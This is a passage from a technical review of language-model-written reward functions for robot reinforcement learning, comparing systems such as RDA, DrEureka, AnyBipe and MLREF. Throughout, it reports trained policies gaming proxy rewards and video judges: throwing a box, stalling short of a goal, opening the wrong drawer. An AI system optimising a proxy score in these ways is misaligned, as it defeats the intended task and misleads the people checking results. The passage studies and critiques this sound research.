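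Refinement also did not clearly beat choosing among several drafts. With the same total number of episodes, Wang and colleagues had the model write three independent rewards, gave each a short trial, and used the best one. This reached 92% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60% on KeyCorridor, and it tied with refinement on UnlockPickup. None of the differences from refinement was statistically significant. A small population search that called the language model four times was also competitive.

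Wang and colleagues used matched prompts to compare Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effects varied with the task and the model, and none of the six contrasts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Without correction, six independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. Refinement may still have a benefit, but these results give no firm evidence that the benefit carries over from one model to another.

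### A false alarm on running robots

The hacking warning caused more obvious trouble when Wang and colleagues applied it to Hopper, a one-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. These tasks have no finish line, so the software always recorded success as false. The mean reward was around 2,000, above the threshold of 0.5. The warning therefore appeared after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful terms from its reward functions.

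On Hopper, the refined rewards produced an average return of 525. When Wang and colleagues trained on the environment's standard reward for the same total of 1,600 episodes, the return was 882. This is good evidence that refinement was a poor use of the training budget, but it doesn't show how much harm the false warnings did, because the refined rewards had only 1,000 episodes of final training. The first 600 went into trials whose policies were thrown away. After 1,000 episodes on the standard reward, the return was 453, slightly below the 525 from the refined rewards.

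To fix the problem, Wang and colleagues replaced the hacking warning for these robots with a check on the trend in the return. The new version warns the model if the average return falls by more than 10% from the first half of a trial to the second, or changes by less than 5%. It also advises the model to keep its bonuses below 10% of a typical episode's return.

The false warnings stopped, but the scores barely changed. HalfCheetah's return went from 2,040 to 2,215, about the same as the 2,190 for one-shot rewards, and Hopper's went from 525 to 472. Both changes are small compared with the variation between seeds. The model may have removed terms that looked useful but had little effect, or the advice in the new version may have caused new problems.

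The new version also leaves these robots without any check for reward hacking. A steadily rising return satisfies the new version even if the robot earns it by moving in a way nobody wanted. In the grid worlds, the software separately recorded whether the agent had reached the goal, which made the check possible. A running robot would need a comparable measure of how it moves.

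## When the goal is reached in the wrong way

Checking whether a robot reached its goal catches policies that collect reward without doing the task, but not policies that do the task in an unwanted way. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, includes one in which the robot must deliver a large box. The delivery counts as a success, and the episode ends, as soon as the box is within 10 centimetres of the target horizontally, whatever its height or speed. The robot can therefore succeed by pushing the box to the target or by throwing it there.

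A search that ranks rewards by success doesn't distinguish between these two robots. Suppose one in ten of the rewards a model writes leads to throwing, one in fifty leads to careful pushing, and the rest fail. Among 40 rewards, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if the search picks at random among those that succeed, it picks a thrower five times out of six, however many rewards the model writes. If throwing succeeds more reliably than pushing, the chance of picking a pusher is even lower. ICPL avoids the problem by asking people to choose between videos, but then someone has to watch every candidate.

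### Judging the film instead of the result

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, handed the watching to GPT-5, which they used as a vision-language model, meaning one that interprets images as well as text. Their system, RDA, works in five rounds:

1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks. For the box there were seven, from standing upright to stopping the box within 10 centimetres of the target.
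2. It writes four reward functions for a tabletop task, or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum with terms for the subtasks.
3. The system trains a policy on each reward and films three episodes.
4. GPT-5 receives images from each film, together with the values of the reward terms at those moments. It scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains each score.
5. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then it revises the code.

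The average subtask score replaces the success rate as the fitness function. GPT-5's prompt still includes the benchmark code that defines success, along with an instruction to add a large one-time bonus for meeting that condition.

In one round of the box task, the humanoid crouched and pushed the box with its torso. GPT-5 scored the subtask about the hands 0.5 because their contact with the box was weak and uneven. It then reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the rear of the box throughout the push.

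The published first draft of the reward already tied the reward for forward speed to the position of the hands. However, it used the average of the two hands' scores, so a robot with one hand in place could still earn half the reward. It also rewarded the robot for having the box near the target, whatever the hands were doing. The revision multiplied both rewards by the lower of the two hand scores. For forward motion, this gives

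f × min(left hand, right hand)

where f grows with the box's speed towards the target. If either hand is far from the box, the robot earns almost nothing for moving it.

The repair is less strict than it sounds because the hand score measures distance rather than contact. A hand hovering 5 centimetres behind the centre of the rear face scores about 0.77, while one pressed against the same face 20 centimetres to the side of the centre scores about 0.36. The code therefore rewards keeping the hands close together near the middle, whether or not they touch the box.

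The first draft had two other flaws that are missing from the revision notes. It compared the height of the robot's pelvis with 1.65 metres, which is presumably the height of its head, so the term for standing tall was close to zero even when the robot stood upright. It also made waiting near the goal more rewarding than finishing. Success gave a reward of 8 and ended the episode. With the discount factor of 0.98, waiting is better if it gives more than 0.16 per step. A box parked just outside the 10-centimetre limit gave about 0.245 per step from three terms alone, for a discounted total of about 12.

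In the published example, the robot did stay crouched, and it leaned on the box just short of the target until time ran out. GPT-5 detected that the box had not quite reached the target but did not identify that the reward favoured stopping there. But the published analysis and the published code use different names for the reward terms, so the film may show a policy trained on another draft of the reward.

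### Alignment and success

To measure whether the robots followed their instructions, Lee and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4.1, watch videos of the final policies and rate them from 1 to 5, then converted the average to an alignment rate from 0 to 1. They ran Eureka with the same GPT-5 model, instructions and training budget, and also trained policies on the benchmarks' hand-designed rewards. The sparse reward in the table is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. ManiSkill is a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm.

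| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-designed | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The study's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the hand-designed rewards on HumanoidBench, but its table gives 0.16 and 0.05, which match the averages across the four individual tasks.

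The box task shows the gap between success and alignment most clearly. Eureka's policies delivered the box in 95% of episodes but had an alignment rate of only 0.29, because the robot threw it. RDA's policies always delivered it and had an alignment rate of 0.67. Policies trained with the hand-designed reward never delivered it. A similar gap appeared in one ManiSkill task, standing a peg upright, where Eureka's policies succeeded every time but had an alignment rate of 0.46.

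During RDA's search on the box task, success reached 100% within the first two rounds, when alignment was about 0.30. Alignment then rose to 0.68. A search guided by success alone would have had nothing left to improve after the second round.

Lee and colleagues added the parts of RDA to Eureka one at a time to find out which part mattered. They did this for the box task and for a ManiSkill task in which the arm plugs in a charger.

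| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Plus training from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Plus film analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Plus subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Film analysis accounts for 0.47 of the 0.53 rise in alignment. That step gave GPT-5 the value of every reward term at each moment of the film as well as the images, so the gain may not all come from the images. The benefit of subtasks is less certain, because full RDA averaged 0.83 success on these two tasks in the main results, the same as the version without subtasks. This may be because full RDA wrote fewer rewards for the charger task in those results.

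### How much weight the ratings can bear

The basketball task is a reason to treat the alignment rates with caution. The humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. RDA's policies never scored, but GPT-4.1 gave them a perfect alignment rate of 1.00. Eureka's policies scored in a third of episodes and received a rate of 0.50. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards for catching had discouraged RDA's robot from trying to throw.

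GPT-4.1's instructions reserved the top rating for videos in which the robot achieved every goal, so either the rating or the success check was wrong. This task accounts for more than half of RDA's lead in alignment on HumanoidBench. Without it, RDA averages 0.60 and Eureka 0.46. If GPT-4.1 had given the failed throws 0, RDA's average over all four tasks would be 0.45, slightly below Eureka's 0.47.

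The number of ratings is also unclear. Lee and colleagues describe 60 per task (three seeds, five videos per seed and four ratings per video), but all 64 per-task alignment rates are, after rounding, multiples of 1/24. Six ratings per task would produce this pattern, whereas 60 could produce ten times as many different values. With only three seeds, one failed training run can also lower a success rate by a third.

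GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company and may give high ratings to the same features of a video. Lee and colleagues chose a different model for the final ratings to reduce this bias, but they didn't check its ratings against human ones. RDA also benefited from its prompt. The worked example for the film analysis describes a humanoid that loses marks for crawling towards a package. This example is similar to one of the test tasks, and Eureka's prompt contained nothing like it.

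The comparison with hand-designed rewards has a different problem. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, including the requirement to push the box with both hands. The benchmark's designers did not write their rewards for that wording, so it would be unfair to blame them for every low alignment rate. The hand-designed rewards' success rate of 0.05 is harder to excuse, since it doesn't depend on the wording. Even so, RDA could try 40 rewards per humanoid task, using 240 to 360 GPU hours, while each hand-designed reward was a single fixed attempt.

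### Racing without a fitness function

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) did compare a model's judgements with people's. The goal was an agent that wins races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Nobody had a formula for sportsmanship, so the search had no fitness function.

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. The system then ranked the agents by having GPT-4.1 compare every pair, using video and recorded driving data. One of the researchers watched the top-ranked agent and commented on its driving for the next round.

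To evaluate the final agents, the researchers started them in last place against 19 computer-controlled cars. They disqualified any agent that spent more time colliding with other cars or off the track than the worst of five agents of the GT Sophy type. GT Sophy is Sony's champion-level racing agent, which trains on a reward that experts refined by hand. The researchers ran the whole search ten times in each version:

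| Version | Passed the sportsmanship limits | Finished ahead of GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the person's comments with a model's made the agents much less likely to pass. If the two versions were equally good, a difference as large as 10 against 3 would occur only about three times in 1,000. The other differences could be due to chance. Collision time and time off the track are also only proxies for sportsmanship, but the search never used them, so they are a fairer test than a score it was maximising.

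Ten people who knew the game then compared pairs of agents from the searches, using only the videos. They agreed with each other 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time when it had both video and driving data, 71% with the data alone, and 63% with the video alone. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the model's agreement above chance therefore came from the driving data, which is a further reason to doubt that images alone explain RDA's improvement.

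The generated rewards were also more alike than they looked. When Ma, Subramanian and colleagues adjusted each reward's weights to match the best generated reward as closely as possible, the average correlation with it was nearly 1. GPT-4o had mostly used similar terms with different weights. A generated reward's similarity to GT Sophy's had little to do with how well its agent raced.

### Gaits that look right

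*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) tested film-based reward design on styles of movement, such as a four-legged robot trotting or crawling sideways like a crab. ROOT stores its rewards in a tree, as RF-Agent does, and it also stores Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions of the filmed behaviour. Before each revision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes a change, criticises it, and decides which earlier reward to build on.

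Three other models rated the final policies from 1 to 5 for posture and limb coordination. ROOT averaged 4.14 across seven tasks, while the best of five other systems, *Language to Rewards* from 2023, averaged 3.56. Each system's policies came from a single search per task, and the three evaluation seeds varied only the test episodes, so the results don't show how much the outcome would change if the search were repeated.

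Sadikoglu and colleagues also calculated an accuracy score from the simulator's data, and it sometimes contradicted the ratings. These are the results for trotting:

| System | Rating (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

LAPP trains a policy on a language model's preferences between recorded movements. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't establish correct coordination. Their warning is sensible, but the ratings may be less wrong than they look. Accuracy for this task is the product of four scores, for staying upright, matching the commanded speed, coordinating the feet, and moving smoothly. A robot with a perfect trot could therefore score close to zero if it moved at the wrong speed.

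Human judges favored ROOT less strongly than the models did. In three of the tasks, people compared its videos with those of the other systems and preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of cases, excluding ties.

ROOT's results also suggest that film of the robot isn't enough on its own. On the same three tasks, the full system's average rating was 3.98. The average fell to 2.80 without access to earlier experiments, and to 1.84 without film as well. Sadikoglu and colleagues didn't test a version with earlier experiments but no film, so it is unclear how much film adds when the system already has those experiments.

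The trot carried over to a physical robot. In seven or eight trials per controller, its rhythm was more regular than that of the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-designed reward. The manufacturer's controller came closer to moving the two legs of each diagonal pair at exactly the same time.

### How often the judges are wrong

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared progress scores from 22 vision-language models with human-checked scores for 2,831 videos, mostly of real robots. On the scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5, the model that analyses the films in RDA, was off by 0.81 points on average. Its error ranged from 0.28 on one group of videos to 1.37 on another, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence that it will score another accurately.

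An error of 0.81 points is about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as large as RDA's lead over Eureka in alignment on HumanoidBench. Averaging many ratings reduces random errors, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a consistent preference for certain movements.

Studies of computer-generated robot videos had similar results, though they involved no trained policies. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.4's judgments of whether a robot had completed its task matched people's relatively well, but could not replace human judgments where fine visual detail mattered. In *RoboJudge* (2026), some models inferred from an incorrect final state that a task was complete.

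Accuracy matters even more when the judge's rating is itself the reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a physical robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward. This table shows success over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, trained to rate robot videos | 50% | 80% |
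| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

### Training on a judge's ratings

In RDA and ROOT, the judge only helps to choose and revise rewards, and the policy never trains on the judge's ratings. Training on them directly gives the policy many more chances to find behaviour that the judge overrates. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy for a nut-assembly task collected high ratings without ever succeeding. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that training with general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini fails mainly in this way. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate scores to robots that were only close to the goal.

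Such failures are easy to notice if someone checks the true success rate, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which that check would have been reassuring. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer, and its reward came from Robometer, a model trained to score robot videos. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

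On the usual test, which compares a random success with a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. The overall figure was higher because most failures were episodes in which the arm achieved little, and these are easy to recognise.

The effect follows from how this kind of training works. If a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, the best policy produces each episode with a frequency proportional to

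old frequency × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The arm began with about 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. Suppose the judge scores the first two equally, and higher than the other failures by exactly β. Both then become 2.7 times as common relative to the other failures, and the new shares are about 30%, 25% and 45%. Success has nearly doubled, and so has opening the wrong drawer.

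Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to a second task, in which the arm had to stack a particular cube. Before training, they predicted that the policy would learn to stack the wrong cube in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but not in the other two.

The problem also appeared on a physical arm, where the policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training. Luo and colleagues reduced these errors by rendering each simulated episode again before Robometer scored it, with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of the physical trials and succeeded about as often as before the change.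 The same method wouldn't stop a humanoid from throwing a box, since the box is the object it was told to move.

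## Missing safety terms and transfer to physical robots

A simulated humanoid that throws its package can't overheat a motor or break its wrist. In simulation, a policy loses no reward for violent movement unless the reward function penalises it or the simulator ends the episode. On a physical robot, the same movement can trigger an emergency stop, damage the machine or hurt someone nearby. Penalties on effort, abrupt actions and contact forces therefore matter most when the policy runs on a physical robot, but a search that scores reward functions in simulation does little to favour them.

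### What costs nothing in a simulator

Many policies for legged robots don't set torques directly. They choose a target angle for each joint, and a formula converts it into a torque:

torque = K × (target − angle) − D × speed

Here speed is how fast the joint is turning. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used K = 20 and D = 0.5 for a small four-legged robot. If the policy shifts a target by 1 radian between steps, the commanded torque immediately changes by 20 newton-metres. An idealised motor supplies this without delay, heat or wear, so the policy can jerk its targets back and forth at every step if that makes the robot slightly faster.

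Physical motors respond differently from simulated ones. In *Into My Arms* (2026), a study of a robot that carries objects and people, the torques on the real robot differed substantially from those in simulation. The simulation used an ideal torque formula, whereas the robot used several nested controllers. The robot also shuts down when a commanded torque exceeds its rated limit.

Simulated contact can also differ from real contact. The designers of that robot had fixed a simulated wheelchair in place, and some policies learned to push hard against it while setting down their load, which would have tipped over a real wheelchair. The designers enlarged the chair's outline in the simulator, which kept the robot from touching the real one.

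Another solution is to penalise force directly. *SLAC* (2025) penalises large actions, abrupt changes in action, collisions and excessive force in all its tasks on a real robot. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025), a robot lifting a dumbbell loses reward for sudden changes in the force on its hand, which discourages it from slamming the hand into the ground. It also loses reward for bending its wrist, a penalty meant to protect the arm.

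A robot can complete its task even when its movements are too abrupt, so a success rate can miss the problem. *AGILE* (2026) reports that a physical humanoid performed the same dance with and without a technique for smoothing its policy, but the motors oscillated audibly without the smoothing.

Adding a smoothness term may not be enough, because jerky motion can still increase the total reward if it gains more from another term than it loses to the penalty. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) used a physical humanoid to compare weighted smoothness terms with a constraint on smoothness. The constraint reduced the average change in the upper body's actions from 0.25 to 0.10 and more than halved its joint acceleration.

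The right weight also depends on the simulator. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a simulated humanoid's joint acceleration rose almost fivefold when it was trained with coarser time steps, partly because the simulator no longer averaged out brief spikes in contact forces. An acceleration penalty that is mild in one simulator could therefore dominate the reward in another.

Having vision-language models rate videos of the robot doesn't solve this problem either. When Fu and colleagues had four of these models rate the humanoid's movement, all four tended to rate jerkier clips higher, with an average correlation of 0.66. A search guided by such ratings could lead to movements that put more strain on the robot's motors.

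### The safety instruction in DrEureka

DrEureka adapts Eureka to physical robots. Ma and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompt, then had GPT-4 choose how to vary the simulated physics during training. Their main test was to make a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run forward at 2 metres per second.

The prompt without the instruction asked only for that speed. GPT-4's final reward was

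R = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25c − 0.25ω

where v is the forward speed, c is the change in action since the previous step, and ω is how fast the body rotates. The robot reached 1.83 metres per second in simulation, but it dragged its hip and three of its feet along the ground. On the physical robot, the policy fell on its face at the starting line.

This reward did include a smoothness penalty, but it had no term for the robot's height or tilt. The rotation penalty doesn't penalize a constant tilt, because the robot isn't rotating while it holds that angle.

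The safety instruction told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot. It asked for steady movement with minimal changes in action, a torso height near 0.34 metres, a level body, and joints that stay within their limits. The new reward multiplied five terms:

R = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5e) × exp(−0.1c) × L

Here h is the torso height, and e measures how far the direction of gravity, seen from the robot's body, differs from straight down. L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise.

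A torso 14 centimetres too low halves this reward, and a 10-degree tilt cuts it by 58%. Because the terms are multiplied, the robot loses a share of its whole reward, including the part for speed. It therefore has much less incentive to adopt a dragging gait than under the old reward.

The robot trained on the new reward was slower in simulation, at 1.70 metres per second, but it ran at 1.21 on the real track. Because the fitness function measured only speed, it would have given the reward that failed a higher score. A steady 1.83 metres per second scores 0.89 per step, compared with 0.70 for a steady 1.70.

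This is good evidence that the instruction helped, but not that GPT-4 could identify on its own which terms a physical robot needs. Each of the four added or revised safety terms corresponds to a request in the prompt, and a person supplied the target height. GPT-4 wrote code for these requirements and chose how to combine them. The resulting reward still had no term for torque or collisions, both of which the hand-designed reward penalises.

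### Separating the reward from the randomised physics

No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers often use domain randomisation, which means training a policy in simulation with many different values for friction, weight and motor strength. The policy may fail on the real robot if the ranges of these values are too narrow, and may not learn the task well if they are too wide.

To find suitable ranges, Ma and colleagues varied one physical quantity at a time to see within what limits the policy trained on the safe reward still worked. They gave these limits to GPT-4, which chose 16 sets of ranges within them. In one set, it narrowed friction from 0–10 to 0.5–5. The researchers then trained policies on each set and tested them on a 5-metre track. The table shows the averages and standard deviations.

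| Reward | Randomised physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated without safety instruction | None | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Generated with safety instruction | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Generated with safety instruction | Hand-designed | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| Generated with safety instruction | Generated, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
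| Generated with safety instruction | Generated, best of 16 sets | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hand-designed | Hand-designed | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |

With the same hand-designed physics ranges, robots trained with the generated reward were only 0.03 metres per second faster than those trained with the hand-designed one. Switching to GPT-4's ranges added another 0.31. Most of DrEureka's average lead therefore seems to come from the randomisation. Ma and colleagues didn't test the hand-designed reward with GPT-4's ranges, which might have increased its robots' speed just as much.

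Each set of ranges had three training seeds, and several of the distances are consistent with exactly three runs. For example, runs of 5, 5 and 4.5 metres would give 4.83 ± 0.29. The hand-designed configuration must have had more than three runs, since its standard deviation is too large for three runs on a 5-metre track. With so few runs, a difference of 0.03 is almost no evidence about which reward is better.

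The hand-designed reward was also used for a harder task. It trained the robot to follow a range of speeds, with targets that rose gradually, while the generated reward trained it only to move at 2 metres per second. But when Ma and colleagues fixed the target at 2 metres per second in simulation, training with the hand-designed reward made little progress because it depended on the gradual increase.

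Ma and colleagues claim in their introduction an advantage of 34% in speed and 20% in distance across several surfaces. They used only the best of the 16 sets on the additional surfaces, which included artificial grass and a pavement. On the 5-metre track, the average set was 26% faster than the hand-designed configuration. The researchers had to test all 16 sets on the physical robot to find the best one, because scores from simulations with different physics aren't comparable.

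The safe reward did not guarantee a safe policy, either. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without the measured limits, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, although all 16 used the same reward. Many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Training across the full measured ranges caused a milder problem. The robot ran, but it exerted more torque at its hips than with GPT-4's narrower ranges.

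### When the instruction and the code differ

In DrEureka's other tasks, a request in the prompt didn't always become a term in the reward. For a robot hand rotating a cube, the prompt included a request for a smooth and steady policy. The final reward penalised movement of the cube and unusual finger positions, but not abrupt actions or torque. The hand-designed reward penalised torque and the work done by the motors.

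On the physical hand, the average generated configuration turned the cube by 4.67 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the hand-designed one. But it held the cube for only 16.3 seconds, while the hand-designed one never dropped it. The best generated configuration reached 9.39 radians without dropping the cube. The generated and hand-designed configurations also used different randomised physics, so we can't tell from these results whether the missing terms caused the drops.

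GPT-4 strengthened a smoothness penalty in the reward function for training a Go1 robot to balance on a yoga ball. The prompt included a warning that jittery actions might burn out the motors. In the first published round, the average change in action per step rose from about 1.1 to 3.0 during training. GPT-4 then raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and in the next round the average change was about 1.8 at the end of training. The robot also stayed on the ball almost four times as long.

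The final reward doubled that weight again and added a penalty on large actions. The physical robot balanced for 15.4 seconds on average in the lab, where a person held a horizontal tether to keep it within a small area. There was no hand-designed reward for comparison.

### Checking two-legged robots before deployment

In *AnyBipe*, Yao, He and colleagues (2024) combined safety instructions with an automatic check. They prompted the language model to consider contact forces, joint limits and torque limits. After training, the system ran the most promising policies in a different simulator before allowing them onto a physical robot.

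The basic check looked for falls, collisions between parts of the robot, and violations of joint or torque limits. A stricter check also flagged large changes in action, high total torque, excessive tilt and, where the simulator could measure them, hard footfalls. To evaluate these checks, Yao and colleagues generated 240 rewards for each of three robots:

| Robot | Passed the basic check | Passed both checks |
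|---|---|---|
| P1 | 58.7% | 26.2% |
| Unitree H1 | 65.4% | 18.8% |
| Turin | 52.9% | 15.4% |

Even with safety instructions in the prompt, about four in ten rewards failed the basic check, and only one in five passed both checks. Some of the failures may have come from code that didn't run. No prompt without the instructions was tested, so the results don't show how much the instructions helped. They suggest that prompting for safety is a poor substitute for testing the policy.

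The checks were fairly accurate, measured against the safety judgments of people who watched the simulated policies. For the Turin robot, these people judged about one in six of the policies that passed the stricter check to be unsafe. A person watching a simulation may also miss problems that would appear only on hardware.

Yao and colleagues deployed policies on only one physical robot, the P1, which has small points instead of feet. It stayed upright throughout a 30-second test and walked at 0.86 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. It was much worse at standing still, managing only 5.8 of 30 seconds. The penalty for moving when it should have stood still was 5.35 in the training simulator, 6.16 in the second simulator and 11.20 on the robot, so both simulators underestimated the problem.

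P1's success was also partly due to earlier human work. Its prompts included a hand-designed reward, and Yao and colleagues could use a policy trained on that reward to guide the new policies. The test therefore shows that a language model can help produce a working controller for a physical biped, but not that it can do so from a task description alone.

### Efficient but unsuitable gaits

Newer language models don't remove the need to specify how a robot should move. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 and the Text2Reward approach to write a reward function for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot trained on it matched nine commanded speeds in all 20 trials at each speed, never fell, and used less energy per metre than one trained on a hand-designed reward.

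But the robot used the same bounding gait at every speed. At 0.3 metres per second, its legs moved rapidly and its body bounced up and down. Low energy use therefore doesn't prove that a gait is suitable, and an energy penalty might not have removed the bouncing.

When the Text2Reward prompt specified a different gait for each range of speeds, the robot failed every trial at 1.9 metres per second and above. Atasever and colleagues' hand-structured reward, with thresholds taken from expert movements, produced the right gait at all nine speeds without a fall. It scored foot contacts over time, whereas the Text2Reward code used only measurements from the current step.

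## Searching for weights and testing a reward before use

A reward function can go wrong by measuring the wrong things or by weighting the right ones badly. In Eureka, the language model rewrites terms and weights together, so when a score drops, it is hard to tell which change caused it. In several later systems, the language model writes the terms and a separate procedure searches for the weights. Other researchers have developed tests that can reject a reward function before anyone spends hours training a policy on it.

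### Weights from training logs

*Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called ERFSL on one simulated task, in which mobile agents collect data from a network of nodes. The agents had to avoid collisions, stay within the borders, reach nodes before their data overflowed, and save energy. GPT-4o wrote a separate reward term for each requirement. It then estimated the typical size of each term and chose weights that put all the terms on the same scale.

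The model also writes four variants of these weights, and the system trains agents on all five sets. The model is then prompted to condense the training logs into a short text, since long lists of numbers make it less reliable. It uses this text to decide which weights to raise or lower and by how much, then combines the changes into five new sets. The search ends when the agents meet the requirements.

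The search needed an average of 0.4 rounds over five repetitions, because the starting weights were already good enough in three of them. Without the scaling step, it needed 1.2 rounds. In a harder test, the researchers made the weight on energy use 500 times too large, and GPT-4o needed 5.2 rounds, or about 26 training runs if each set of weights gets one run.

The search wasn't especially fast, since dividing that weight by five each round would have corrected the error in four rounds. But the model also had to identify the wrong weight from the logs. A Eureka-style baseline mostly raised other weights in small, random steps and took many more rounds.

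Positive weights can't repair a term with the wrong sign. Xie, Xu and colleagues tested this by turning the penalty for collisions into a reward for them. The Eureka-style baseline only adjusted the weights, even when told in the prompt that the code contained errors. ERFSL found the mistake because it uses a separate prompt to check one term at a time against its requirement and the environment's code. This works well when each requirement is a numerical target, such as zero collisions, but a natural gait has no such target.

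### Weights from correlations

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, built a system that keeps a pool of named reward terms and reuses the successful ones in later rounds. Each term's weight is half the language model's judgement and half a measure of how closely the term tracked performance:

w = 0.5a + 0.5b

Here a is the share of the total weight that the model proposed for the term. To find b, the system calculates the correlation c between the term's value and the task score over the course of training. It allows for a delay of up to ten steps, in case the score responds late, and gives equal importance to the levels of the two quantities and to their changes. It then turns the correlations into shares that add up to 1:

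b = exp(c/0.25) / (the sum of exp(c/0.25) over all terms)

The system averages both parts with their values from earlier rounds. It adds a small bonus to the scores of terms it has rarely tried, then selects up to five terms with the highest scores. If every new version of the pool does clearly worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool.

Tuning weights to a flawed fitness function makes the reward function more flawed in the same way. In the Kettle task, for example, the fitness function checks the position of the spout but not the water. Suppose the model proposes equal weights for a term that rewards bringing the spout close to the bucket and one that rewards tilting the kettle. If their correlations with the fitness score are 0.9 and 0, the formula gives the first term a weight of 0.74 and the second 0.26. The search has worked as designed, but the reward function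 now puts less weight on pouring.

The correlation can mislead even when the fitness function is sound. As with reward reflection, a balance term that works throughout training can look useless, and here its weight then falls automatically. The correlation also doesn't depend on units. If a term measures distance in millimetres instead of metres, its effect on the reward is 1,000 times larger but c stays the same, so the model has to identify the error and rescale the term.

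The prompts might also discourage some of the reward terms that a physical robot needs. They include the instruction "Do NOT assume the behavior needs to be smooth, stable, or human-like," which the model receives before it designs any terms. This instruction may help the model find unusual solutions in a simulator, but it gives little reason to include a smoothness penalty.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 simulated tasks, allowing each system about 80 training runs per task. On seven single-robot tasks, MLREF's average normalised score was 25.2% higher than that of RF-Agent, the better of the other two. On ten tasks with two robot hands, MLREF averaged 0.708, 6.6% higher than Eureka's 0.664, but it had the best result on only two of the ten. Without one of them, Lift Underarm, its average lead over Eureka shrinks from 0.044 to 0.009.

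To test the weighting formula, the researchers had the model choose the weights without it on three tasks. The average result fell to 64% of the full system's, but most of the drop came from one task, stacking blocks, where the score fell from 0.313 (standard deviation 0.244) to 0.044. On the other two tasks, the model's own weights reached 94% and 84% of the full system's result. The formula probably helps, but it is unclear how much.

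### Tuning one term at a time

In CoUR, which Mo (2026) introduced in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, the language model writes several versions of each term. The system then compares the versions and calculates an uncertainty score:

U = 1 − max(similarity of the text, similarity of the meaning)

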